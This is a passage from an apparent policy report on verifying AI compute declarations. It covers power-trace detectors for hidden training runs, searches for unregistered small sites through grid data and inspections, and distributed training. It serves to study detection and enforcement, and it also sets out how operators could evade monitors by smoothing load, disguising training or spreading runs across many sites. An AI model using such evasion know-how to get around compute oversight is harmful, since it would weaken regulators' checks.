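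All of these figures come from single A100s, and the researchers read the energy from the chip's own counter. An outside meter would also include cooling and electrical losses, which would add to the uncertainty. The researchers do not offer a version of the formula for a whole facility, where the declared work could be spread over thousands of chips in many ways. They expect that the pattern of power use over time would rule out more than the total energy does.

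For now, a regulator should treat β as measurement uncertainty, like a meter's error. A residual near zero supports the declared megawatt-hours, but the regulator needs separate evidence for the declared FLOP.

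## Recognising undeclared training in the power trace

An energy total doesn't show how a site's power draw changes from second to second, which depends partly on the kind of computing the site does. Large training runs make power rise and fall in a regular pattern, and inference mostly doesn't. Several detectors now use this difference to recognise training. They do well in tests, but those tests used simulated sites, single chips and small servers rather than a working data centre.

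### The rhythm of training

The rapid swings in a training site's power follow the steps of the calculation. In each cycle, called an iteration, the chips work out how one small batch of data should change the model's parameters, then pause to combine their results before starting on the next batch.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how power use varies during training, with data from a large production run. A chip can draw close to its maximum power while it computes and close to its idle power while it communicates. An iteration takes anything from under a second to tens of seconds, and most of the variation in power in the production run was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz, cycles per second).

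A power spectrum shows how much of a trace's variation occurs at each frequency. A training run with 0.9 iterations a second produces a narrow peak, called a line, at 0.9 Hz. Inference also proceeds in steps, because a model writes its answer a piece of a word at a time. But requests join and leave at every step, so the steps have no constant rhythm and the variation spreads over many frequencies.

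*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the power draw of training and inference sites. Between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, inference power varied more in total than training power, but its spectrum had only about a tenth of the contrast. A detector therefore has to rely on a narrow peak in the spectrum rather than on large power swings.

### Following a line that drifts

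The line is hard to find because it moves. All the chips wait for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for seconds or for hours. In a spectrum of the full five minutes, the line then smears into a low hump. Kimpson and colleagues' detector follows the line as it moves:

1. A meter outside the operator's control records the site's power for five minutes, 20 times a second in the main tests.
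2. Software cuts the trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each. The spectrum covers 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart.
3. The software divides the strength at each frequency by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. The result, the contrast, is 0 for a frequency of median strength and 1 for one that is 2.7 times as strong. Because of this step, a general rise in the site's power does not look like a line.
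4. The software picks one frequency in each frame, so that the resulting path has the highest possible score.
5. If the score is above a threshold, the software reports training.

The score in step 4 is:

score = (total contrast along the path − number of 0.0625 Hz steps the path takes) ÷ number of frames

The score deducts points for steps because a real line usually drifts slowly. Suppose the line moves from 0.875 Hz to 0.9375 Hz between two frames. A path that follows it loses one point, but still scores higher than one that stays put if the contrast at the new frequency is more than one point above the contrast at the old one. Random noise also produces strong peaks, but successive peaks are usually several steps apart, so the deductions would cancel most of what a path gained by following them.

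There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all by moving forward one frame at a time and keeping only the best path to each of the 23 frequencies. Researchers already use it to follow faint tones in sonar recordings and to search for gravitational waves.

No formula gives the right threshold. Kimpson and colleagues simulated power traces from sites running inference alongside a few small training jobs, and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of those traces exceeded, about 0.91. An inspector at a real site could do the same with traces from a period without large training runs, but would first have to be sure that none took place then.

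The meter can take as few as two readings a second, as long as each is averaged over no more than half a second. When readings were averaged over one second, the high and low halves of a one-second cycle cancelled out, and detection fell to 32%. A meter that filters out fast variation before sampling needs about 3.4 readings a second, twice the highest frequency in the search.

Billing meters are far too slow for this detector, but grid companies also have faster instruments called phasor measurement units. According to NASPI, a US network of specialists in these instruments, the units are widely used to detect oscillations of about 0.1 to 2 Hz, a range that covers the whole search band. Jenkins (2026), in *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*, warns that they miss or distort the faster oscillations from AI sites, but the detector doesn't need to measure those.

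### Results from simulated sites

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found every training run when the line typically wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A simpler test, which looks for a peak at a fixed frequency, found 98% of runs with a steady line but only 23% when the line wandered by 0.4 Hz.

All of these traces were simulated. Ko and Zhu (2025) built the training part of the simulation in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study the grid, and based it on published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real traces. The unchecked inference part is the bigger weakness, because the false-alarm rate depends on what inference looks like. If real inference is more rhythmic than simulated inference, a threshold that gives 1% false alarms in simulation could give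 many more at a real site.

The search band may also be too narrow. Chatterjee (2026), in *PMU Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, reports a webinar participant's estimate that iteration cycles typically fall between 0.1 and 1 Hz. The search starts at 0.3 Hz, so ordinary runs at the slow end of that range would fall below it. An inspector could search lower frequencies by using longer frames.

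The method works better when a site declares only inference than when it also declares training. The sample site from earlier declares a large training run until 7 April and only inference after that. The declared run should produce a line before that date, so the detector would have trouble distinguishing a second run from it. A line in May would contradict the declaration, even if the site's total energy use were as planned.

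### Results from real chips

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) reports an experiment on one Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100. A sensor clamped around the chip's power cable recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip trained a small model, ran inference or sat idle.

Kimpson's detector uses a statistical model fitted only to power recordings of the declared, permitted work. Here, those recordings covered reading prompts, writing answers and being idle, and contained no examples of training. The detector scores each five-second window by how unusual it is compared with the recordings, and raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows are too unusual.

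On the test day, Kimpson hid short episodes of training, from 5 seconds to 4 minutes long, in declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that counted, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, probably left over from the previous one, so those detections are weaker evidence.

The monitor also raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, while the chip was idle. But the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. Less than half an hour was declared inference, so the true false-alarm rate during inference could be as high as about six an hour.

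An alarm means the chip did something unlike what was declared, but that might not be training. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI computing, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. A register using this method would have to list every kind of work a site does, not just megawatts and dates.

The method's weak point is the recordings of permitted work, which are used both to teach the model what is normal and to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets of recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, a mistake that any inspector would notice. In another test, idle time was missing from the recordings used to teach the model but present in those used to set the threshold. The model rated idle time as very unusual, so the threshold rose to accept it and the monitor accepted training as well. It missed all 188 training episodes and raised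 no alarms on declared work, so it seemed to be working perfectly.

The monitor can fail silently in the same way if its reference recordings contain training, so inspectors need to watch those recordings being made. They should also record on several days, because a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the answer-writing recorded on other days. They should then test the monitor with known training. The working monitor flagged all of it, while the one that had failed silently flagged 0.17%. This test is not enough on its own, because a monitor with a slightly contaminated reference can catch obvious training but miss a run that looks more like permitted work.

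Two other studies used the more usual approach of giving a classifier labelled examples of training and other work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, also clamped a sensor around an H200's power cable, but took 10 million readings a second. With five seconds of data, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not among its labelled examples. Training was recognisable mainly when the chip updated the parameters, because this step depends on memory speed and its current fluctuates less. Accuracy was still about 95% with only 38,000 readings a second, so a much slower sensor could work.

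In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of the chip's own counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, so they needed no separate sensor. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate across nine types of Nvidia chip, in servers with up to eight chips. When they trained it on eight types and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.8% accurate whichever type they left out, which suggests that inspectors would not need a new classifier for every new type of chip. But the operator controls the software that reads the counters, so the results hold only if the hardware prevents anyone from forging the readings. Rahman and Tajdari list the protections that still need to be built.

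| Study | Meter position | Readings per second | Tested on | Result without disguise | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Whole site's supply | 2 or more | Simulated sites | 96–100% of training windows found | 1% of five-minute windows |
| Kimpson | One chip's power cable | 200,000 | One H200 | At least 99.9% of training windows found | 1 alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip's power cable | 10 million | One H200 | 97% accuracy | Included in accuracy |
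| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters in the chip | 1 | Nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 3.06% of windows |

When operators disguise training, the site meter can detect it in as few as 27% of five-minute windows, though it still detects 87% of runs within a day. Detection can fall to 48% for Gargiulo and Kulp's cable sensor without the second test they later added, and to 43% for the chip counters. The drawbacks for operators include 93% more computation to evade the site meter and a 28–69% loss of training speed to evade the cable sensor. The 93% figure comes from a model with only 30 million parameters, so the increase for a leading model could be quite different.

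High accuracy in one laboratory may not carry over to another. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published data and tried it on his own recordings. The version whose examples included disguised training labelled every window of prompt reading as training, although prompt reading was the only kind of inference in those examples. The equipment in the two studies differed somewhat, but equipment would differ between real sites too. The site meter avoids some of this trouble because it checks for one simple pattern, and it is the only one of the four that needs no access to individual chips. It seems the best starting point for a register, provided the results hold up with real traces.

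### False alarms at 1,400 sites

With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, a compliant site would trigger about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 windows. The 1,400 or so data centres that the EIA expects to survey would together trigger about 4,000 a day, more than any regulator could investigate.

False alarms are a bigger problem for detectors on individual chips. Rahman and Tajdari report a false-alarm rate of 3.06% per 30-second window, which means 88 false alarms a day for each chip. The sample site's 80,000 chips would produce about seven million a day. Rahman and Tajdari note that users can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but they would then miss more training.

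Suppose that 14 of the 1,400 sites are running undeclared training, and that the detector finds 96% of training windows. In any five-minute window, it would flag about 13 of those sites and 14 compliant ones, so an alarm would be slightly more likely to be false than true. Over a day, each compliant site would trigger about three alarms and each site with undeclared training about 276, so the two groups would be easy to tell apart.

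A regulator should therefore act on a day's evidence, or a whole run's, and never on a single window. Simply counting alarms works if the regulator decides in advance how long to watch. Kimpson and colleagues prefer a test that can stop at any time. It finds p, the share of training-free windows that scored at least as high as the new one, and gives the new window a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

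The test multiplies the weights together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. At a compliant site the weights average about 1, and the product has at most about a one in 1,000 chance of ever getting that high. A window barely in the top 1% has a weight of 5, so five in a row are enough to raise the alarm. A window that ranks above all 5,000 reference windows has a weight of 35, so two in a row are enough, and the alarm can come within ten minutes.

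In 2,000 simulated days at compliant sites, this test raised three false alarms. At that rate, 1,400 sites would raise about two a day if the regulator restarted the test every morning. Restarting helps because the product tends to shrink during normal operation. After a full day it would be so small that even a very clear training run might take an hour and a half to trigger an alarm, though that delay hardly matters for a run that lasts weeks.

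Like CUSUM, this test assumes independent errors. If a permitted job at a real site looks like training, it will look like training in every window, and pooling the windows will only strengthen the apparent evidence for the wrong answer.

### Other loads with a regular rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, including a non-AI program that repeats the same calculation, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and the cycle of a chip's power controller. They also tested the detector with eight measures of the trace instead of one, and with three ways of combining them or using the trace's shape. Every version classified all five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

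Some of these are probably less of a problem at large sites. On a real A100, the power controller produced a line between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. But controllers on different chips are not synchronised, so across 10,000 chips their combined swing should be about 100 times that of one chip, compared with 10,000 times for synchronised training.

Large batches of inference are more worrying, because the chips may work in step. A developer that tests a new model on a million questions overnight, or runs servers that only read prompts, could produce a line while doing only what it declared. A better meter would not help where the power pattern is the same as in training. One of the five loads went through every step of training and then discarded the result, which no power meter could distinguish from a run that kept it.

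Searches for gravitational waves also pick up lines from their own instruments, so researchers keep a catalogue of known ones to ignore. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a similar list for each data centre. Inspectors would need access to the hardware to compile it, and they could no longer rely on the detector at any frequency on the list. It seems better to use the list to decide which questions to ask first. If a line appears each night when the operator's job logs show a batch of evaluations, inspectors can ask to watch one batch run and compare the traces.

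Some training may also resemble inference, especially reinforcement learning, which can consist mostly of the model attempting a task. The simulated sites ran only ordinary training and fine-tuning, so the detection rates from those simulations may not apply to reinforcement learning.

### Smoothing the swings to protect the grid

Grid companies want data centres to remove the swings that the detector relies on. According to Choukse and colleagues, a utility might limit the variation a site causes between 0.1 and 20 Hz, a range that includes the detector's whole search band. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) cites such oscillations as one reason for the May alert. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* reports that binding standards could take effect in 2027 if FERC approves them.

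Operators have reasons to smooth the load even when they aren't hiding training. Drew Baglino, a former Tesla executive, says in Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) that a 1 GW site may draw 1.5 GW for a split second, which most equipment isn't built for. Baglino's company sells equipment to manage such fluctuations, so the figure may be pessimistic.

There are several ways to get one:

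- Software can give the chips extra calculations during the pauses. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes its use on a large training cluster.
- Newer Nvidia chips can hold their power above a set minimum. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a minimum of 90% of rated power raised energy use by 10.5%.
- Batteries or capacitors in the racks can absorb the swings. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a power supply that spreads a sudden change over 30 seconds or more, and Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, built a 10 kW prototype from $3,500 of parts.
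- A scheduler can delay the start of some training jobs by a few seconds so that their swings partly cancel out, as *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes.

The first two methods use extra energy, which affects the comparison with the declaration. If the operator of the sample site switched on a 90% minimum after filing, its training run could use 10.5% more energy than planned without doing any more training, which would put it outside its 10% tolerance band. Operators should therefore declare what smoothing the site uses and where the equipment is.

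Moderate smoothing may reduce detection only slightly. In the simulations, removing half of the swing near the training frequency lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing 90% or more near the middle of the band lowered the rate to between 45% and 63%. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage that flattens the load completely, but they say such storage would erase the signal at the site's meter.

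Restricting smoothing to keep the signal visible would be a mistake, because the swings can already damage power plants and nobody has yet tried the detector on a real site. Inspectors can instead move the meter to between the storage and the chips, where the swings are still present. A meter on the storage itself would also show the line, since the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

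This is simple if the storage is one large battery beside the building, but Choukse and colleagues think the best place for it is in the racks, so the meters would have to go there too. At 32 chips per rack, the sample site's 80,000 chips would fill 2,500 racks. Inspectors might not need to meter them all, because a large run has the same power rhythm in every rack it uses. If an undeclared run used a tenth of the racks, 30 randomly placed meters would have a 96% chance of covering at least one of those racks.

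## Finding sites that never registered

Comparing declarations with meter readings works only for sites the regulator knows about. Large unregistered sites are fairly easy to find, because a utility knows which of its customers draw 10 MW, and an official can check those customers against the register. Many unregistered companies will not have known that the rule applied to them. A developer trying to avoid registration would be more likely to use small sites. Utilities already have experience searching for small loads, because cannabis growers and cryptocurrency miners have hidden them for years.

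### Cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines

Cannabis growers in British Columbia stole power, typically by running wires around their meters (Invermere Valley Echo, *BC Hydro downgrades smart meter savings*). The provincial utility, BC Hydro, estimated the theft at 500 GWh a year in 2006 and later at 850 GWh, which cost it about 105 million Canadian dollars a year (*Letter from Greg Reimer*, 2016). Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were responsible, each drawing 20 to 40 kW.

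One way to find stolen power is energy balancing, which compares the electricity entering a line with the electricity that customers' meters record. Suppose 5,000 kWh flow into a neighbourhood's line in an hour, the customers' meters add up to 4,840 kWh, and engineers expect to lose 130 kWh as heat in the wires. The remaining 30 kWh suggest that someone is taking 30 kW without paying. The estimate of losses has to be accurate, because losses a quarter higher than expected would explain the whole gap.

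BC Hydro cut annual electricity theft by more than 80%, according to its *Smart Metering program*. Parshall gives this as an example of finding hidden loads from the grid side, but energy balancing probably explains only part of the drop. BC Hydro's *Smart Metering & Infrastructure Program Quarterly Update Report No. 20* (2015) shows that theft had been falling since 2012, while the utility began connecting the devices for balancing whole lines only in October 2014. Smart meters at customers' premises and field inspections probably caused most of the earlier decline. The 80% figure also depends on the estimate of 850 GWh. Adrian Dix, an opposition politician, accused the utility of inventing its theft figures. Reimer denied this and cited a university study.

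The project did show that a utility can balance its lines fairly cheaply. BC Hydro had planned 30,000 measurement points but found that 9,000 were enough, and that equipment already on the grid or on order could provide them. This saved about 32 million Canadian dollars.

Chelan County in Washington State had a problem closer to the one a register would face. In 2018 its utility had approved 22 large computing loads, averaging 13.5 MW in total, and was also finding cryptocurrency mines it had not approved, according to Lake Chelan Now's *PUD Commissioners Halt Work on Applications from Bitcoin and Similar Data Operations*. Many were in homes. Staff found them by reviewing meter readings, as the local station KPQ reported, and one sign was a large, sustained rise in use. The utility cut off three mines because they drew enough power to create a fire risk (CoinDesk's *Washington State County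 Shuts Down 'Unauthorized' Crypto Miners*).

Malaysia's search has been less successful. Eng (2025) reports in *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* that the national utility found 13,827 premises using electricity illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025, and lost RM4.57 billion, or about RM800 million a year. In May 2026 a deputy minister still put the annual loss at RM700 million (Malay Mail, 2026).

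Smart meters do not seem to have found the biggest Malaysian mines. They detected 5,133 electricity thefts between 2021 and 2025, with losses of RM41 million, according to The Star's *More than 5,000 electricity theft cases detected through Smart Meters* (2026). That is about RM8,000 per case, compared with RM330,000 per mining site. The utility also uses drones, handheld heat detectors and meters on transformers. The name on an account can also mislead inspectors. The journalists Khoo and Yunus report 85 cases in which someone had misused an innocent person's identity.

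Parshall also reports that inspectors in Russia visit a flat if it uses more than 30–40% of its building's electricity, and that Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers whose load averaged more than 3.8 kW.

A small AI site would be about the size of these loads and, like a mine, would run day and night. But an AI developer could afford to pay for its electricity. Energy balancing finds only electricity that no customer's meter records, so a site that pays its bills would leave no gap. The utility would also have little reason to look for a paying customer unless a regulator asked it to. Chelan County is the best precedent because its staff found the mines from meter readings and the offence was running a large load without approval.

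A success rate that satisfies a utility could also be too low for overseeing AI. BC Hydro expected thieves to take no more than 175 GWh a year after its campaign, according to its *Smart meter fact sheet*. At the earlier estimate of 56 GWh per run on H100s, 175 GWh would power three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each year.

### How a 16-chip site shows up on the grid

Parshall studies how to find undeclared AI sites in the US from electricity data. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. If each chip uses 1 kW and cooling adds 60%, the site draws about 26 kW around the clock, as much as roughly 20 American households. That practically rules out running it in an ordinary home, but whether the load is noticeable elsewhere depends on where in the grid someone measures it.

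| Level of the grid | Typical load | Share taken by a 16-chip site |
|---|---|---|
| Long-distance transmission line | Tens of MW to several GW | About 0.1% at 115 kilovolts, under 0.01% at 345 kilovolts and above |
| Transmission substation | Hundreds of MW | About 0.01% |
| Distribution substation | 10–100 MW | 0.03–0.3% |
| Feeder, the line from a substation to a neighbourhood | About 6.5 MW at peak | About 1% of the load on one of its three wires at peak, 3–5% at the daytime minimum |
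| Transformer for commercial customers | Up to about 3 MW | 1% or more |
| Transformer for a few homes | 25–50 kW | From half to more than all |

Such a site would not show up in a regional total, but it might in measurements from a single feeder. The US has about 200,000 feeders, and most have a safety device that also measures the load, accurate to 6 to 18 kW according to Parshall. The device could register a 26 kW load switching on, but other loads on the line also switch on and off. At a 1 MW substation meter, ordinary daytime jumps were 30 to 53 kW. At night, though, a 26 kW jump was seven to eight times the usual variation. On data from the Caltech campus, energy balancing made the jump five to seven times the variation even by day.

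These results come from a well-metered campus, and Parshall could not find public recordings from a utility's feeder device on which to repeat the test. The comparisons also use typical variation, not the largest jumps that ordinary equipment causes. Across 200,000 feeders, even rare jumps would cause many false alarms.

A simpler test uses the customer's meter. About 85% of American commercial meters already record electricity use every 15 minutes or every hour, which is enough to calculate average load and load factor (average load divided by peak load). Most businesses close at night, so their load factor is typically about 0.5, while an AI site that runs around the clock has a load factor close to 1. An operator that ran its chips only half the time to look like an ordinary business would lose half of their computing.

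Parshall calls a site with its own meter "bare" and finds that few buildings resemble one. About 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW. Among those averaging more than 50 kW, few have a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. Six of the 796 real buildings in a sample did, as did about eight of the 492,000 in a national computer model. If the sample's share held nationally, officials would have to check about 3,700 buildings, which is still manageable.

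But the comparison leaves out the roughly 450,000 buildings that average between 25 and 50 kW, which a 26 kW site would most resemble. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are much more pessimistic about small sites, arguing that even a steady 100 kW load does not stand out because so many shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges run refrigeration or equipment all night. Unlike Parshall, who tested larger buildings, they did not measure how steady those loads are, so Parshall's evidence is better for the buildings it covers. Someone needs to run the same test on the smaller buildings.

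### How many inspections it would take

A "cloaked" site, in Parshall's terms, is behind the meter of a larger business, so its 26 kW is part of the host's load. Parshall assumes that a host's extra load would be noticeable if it made up more than a fifth of the host's total. That leaves about 235,000 American sites that could host 16 chips. Grid data cannot narrow the list further, so inspectors would visit hosts at random. The chance of success follows in four steps:

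1. If inspectors visit n of the N possible hosts, the chance that they visit any particular one is n/N.
2. The chance that they miss it is 1 − n/N.
3. If k hosts have a hidden site, the chance of missing all of them is about (1 − n/N)ᵏ.
4. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ.

Parshall calculates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 131 sites with 16 chips each to finish within two years. If inspectors visit n of 235,000 candidate sites at random in that time, the chance that they miss all 131 is about (1 − n/235,000)¹³¹. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to equal 0.05, which gives n ≈ 5,300, or about 2,650 visits a year.

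For a 95% chance, n is close to 3N/k whenever k is fairly large, so if there are ten times as many hidden sites, inspectors need about a tenth as many visits. The biggest runs are therefore the easiest to find. The table covers the case where the developer has enough memory at each site and inspectors know what size of site to look for.

| Training run | 16-chip sites | 128-chip sites | 2,048-chip sites |
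|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 sites, 24,100 visits a year | 2 sites, 8,200 visits | 1 site, 330 visits |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 sites, 2,650 visits | 18 sites, 1,630 visits | 1 site, 330 visits |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 sites, 270 visits | 174 sites, 180 visits | 12 sites, 80 visits |

Finding a larger site takes fewer visits, mainly because fewer businesses could host it. A 2,048-chip site draws 3.3 MW, and fewer than a thousand American businesses are big enough to absorb that load.

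Parshall's benchmark is the roughly 30,000 workplace inspections that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration carries out in the US each year. Every case in the table requires fewer visits than that. In Parshall's worst case for the inspector, where small sites can also hide within much larger hosts, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would require about 40,000 visits a year, which exceeds the benchmark. The number is about 6,700 for 10²⁶ and 800 for 10²⁷.

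The table stops at 10²⁵ FLOP, but the draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴. Two 16-chip sites could complete a run of that size in two years. With k = 2, the formula gives about 91,000 visits a year, three times the benchmark. Random inspection could therefore help enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would be a poor way to enforce the treaty's limit of 10²⁴.

### Testing the assumptions

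The calculation assumes that an inspector who visits the right host always finds the chips. If the inspector has only a one-in-two chance of finding them, most of the numbers in the table double, and the 10²⁵ case with 16-chip sites needs about 48,000 visits.

Another weak point is the rule that extra load would be noticed if it made up more than a fifth of a host's total. A business whose load rises by a quarter may have bought new equipment, and the utility may never ask. If this screening failed completely, inspectors would have to consider nearly all of the 943,000 buildings that average more than 25 kW, four times as many as with the screening, and the 10²⁶ case would need more than 10,000 visits a year. Parshall also says that an AI system wrote the paper's appendices and most of its footnotes, which hold many of the technical details, so an independent recount of the possible hosts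 would be worthwhile.

If inspectors found one of 131 sites and learned nothing about the others, the developer would lose less than 1% of its chips and could continue the run. But investigators could use that site to look for others by questioning the host, tracing who bought the chips and looking for similar customers. Using many sites also raises the developer's risk of exposure, because each host has staff who might talk and, by Parshall's estimate, each site needs a technician about once a year.

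The two-year period has little effect on how many visits inspectors must make each year. Parshall bases it on the slower progress that a treaty might bring. At today's pace, the longest training run worth starting lasts about four and a half months. To finish in that time, a developer would need more than five times as many chips, spread over about 700 sites. Inspectors would need only about 1,000 visits to find one site, but they would have to make them within four and a half months, which is again about 2,650 a year.

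All of this applies to a single country whose meters the inspectors can trust. A government that broke an agreement itself could alter the meter data or refuse to share them, so the method is better suited to catching private companies. A developer could also spread a run across borders. If it split the 131 sites equally between two countries of the same size, and only one of them made 2,650 visits a year, the chance of finding at least one site would fall from 95% to 78%. If both countries made that many visits, the chance would be 95% again.

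Parshall also leaves out off-grid sites, which a regulator would have to find from the evidence described earlier, such as air permits and fuel deliveries.

Better chips and algorithms will make hidden sites harder to find. With cooling, eight B200s draw about 18 kW, compared with 26 kW for 16 H100s, which do slightly less work. A smaller load fits into more buildings, so N rises. Better algorithms also reduce k. If algorithms keep tripling in efficiency each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 10²⁵ in two years, and the visits needed will rise from 2,650 to 24,100 a year. If efficiency improves by only 50% a year, as Parshall assumes under a treaty, the same change would take nearly six years.

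### Training one model at many sites

Small sites threaten a training limit only if a developer can train one model across many of them. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps before the sites combine their results. This needs far less communication than combining results after every step, so ordinary internet connections may be enough.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated distributed training runs on sites within the treaty's 16-chip limit, with up to two years to finish. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needed two sites and $1.6 million of hardware. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needed 34 sites and $31 million, about three times the cost of using one data centre. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needed 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

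The resulting models would be worse than models trained in an ordinary run with the same number of FLOP. The copies diverge between exchanges, and because each site has limited memory, the developer has to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ FLOP run would produce a model no better than one from an efficient ordinary run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator that cares about capability should therefore worry less about this run than about an ordinary run of the same size.

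Parshall used a modified version of Rahman's simulator with faster connections, and found that 298 sites within the treaty's memory limit would be enough for 10²⁶ FLOP. Less efficient distributed training needs more sites, which makes it easier to catch. Inspectors would need about 1,170 visits a year if there were 298 sites, but only about 75 if there were 4,706.

Nobody has tested either figure at this scale. The largest published run using this family of methods took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, but some of the simulated runs have thousands of sites. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good training data, which is doubtful for the largest runs. The estimates for 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP are more believable, and random inspections are least likely to find runs of those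 sizes.

Rahman thinks sites below the reporting threshold could not be detected from their heat or electricity use. Parshall's results suggest that this is too pessimistic for a site on its own meter, at least in a country with good meter data. Rahman is mostly right about sites inside a larger host, since the grid data only produce a list of places to inspect. Rahman thinks limiting internet speed and monitoring internet traffic would probably not work, and recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, and requiring registration for clusters above a limit on memory as well as computing power.

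A developer could also rent chips from several cloud companies and keep each order below the reporting threshold. Ansari compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. The data centres might all be registered and their energy declarations accurate, so a search for missing sites would find nothing. The regulator would need the cloud companies' customer records.

### Where detection breaks down

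Koopmanschap and Barten looked for the size at which each method of finding hidden data centres stops working. They think sites with 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 MW, are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, if nobody deliberately conceals them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. If operators do conceal their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

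Electricity data are less useful for finding smaller data centres because more customers have similar power demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Smelters, paper mills, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines use power in a similar way to data centres. The US alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10 GW.

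The 10 MW limit is uncertain because it rests on one analysis of satellite images, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also consider each method mostly on its own. A building that looks ordinary from above may have an unusual electricity bill, so using both satellite images and bills would shorten the list of suspected sites.

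Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as models come to need less computation, the first part of an agreement to fail will be finding hidden sites. Tracking new chips through their narrow supply chain should hold up better. If governments could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered site, inspectors would need to search only for chips sold before the agreement began.

Those older chips are still a serious gap. Koopmanschap and Barten say Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Parshall's 131 sites would need only about 2,100 chips in total, or 0.01% of the world's supply.

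## Confidentiality, search powers and penalties

To check declarations and look for unregistered sites, a regulator needs information that companies and households usually keep private. US law restricts how an agency can get this information and what it can do with it. For example, if a company answers a confidential statistical survey, the government can hardly ever use the answers against it.

### What electricity figures give away

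Operators resist disclosure mainly because a competitor could learn a lot from their electricity use. A competitor could work out from the sample site's planned peak of 100 MW and its PUE that the site has about 80,000 H100s. The yearly total shows how busy those chips are. If the operator filed a new planned peak of 150 MW, competitors would learn that it wanted 40,000 more chips, and so would the landowners and turbine makers it was about to bargain with. The entry for the training run is even more sensitive, because it suggests when a new model will be ready.

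Secrecy is easier to justify for plans than for capacity. Anyone who buys satellite images can already make a rough estimate of a large site's capacity, but the images don't show next year's training schedule. Disclosing a whole company's past energy use seems fairly harmless, since a few companies already publish these totals. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 major operators of AI data centres, according to which Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres' electricity use separately from the rest of the business, and only Google revealed how much its AI hardware used.

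Researchers want more than this because they have to forecast demand. *To Build a Reliable and Affordable Grid, We Need Better Data* (Sattler, 2026) describes how the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, built a forecast from news reports, utility filings and expensive private databases. The databases were incomplete, and the forecast soon went out of date. Utilities rely on similar guesswork when they decide whether to build power plants that may last 30 years or more.

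People living near a proposed site want to know how big it is before local officials approve it, because they will have to put up with the noise and exhaust, and perhaps higher bills. Officials often can't tell them. Developers may ask officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement before sharing any details, and often apply through subsidiaries.

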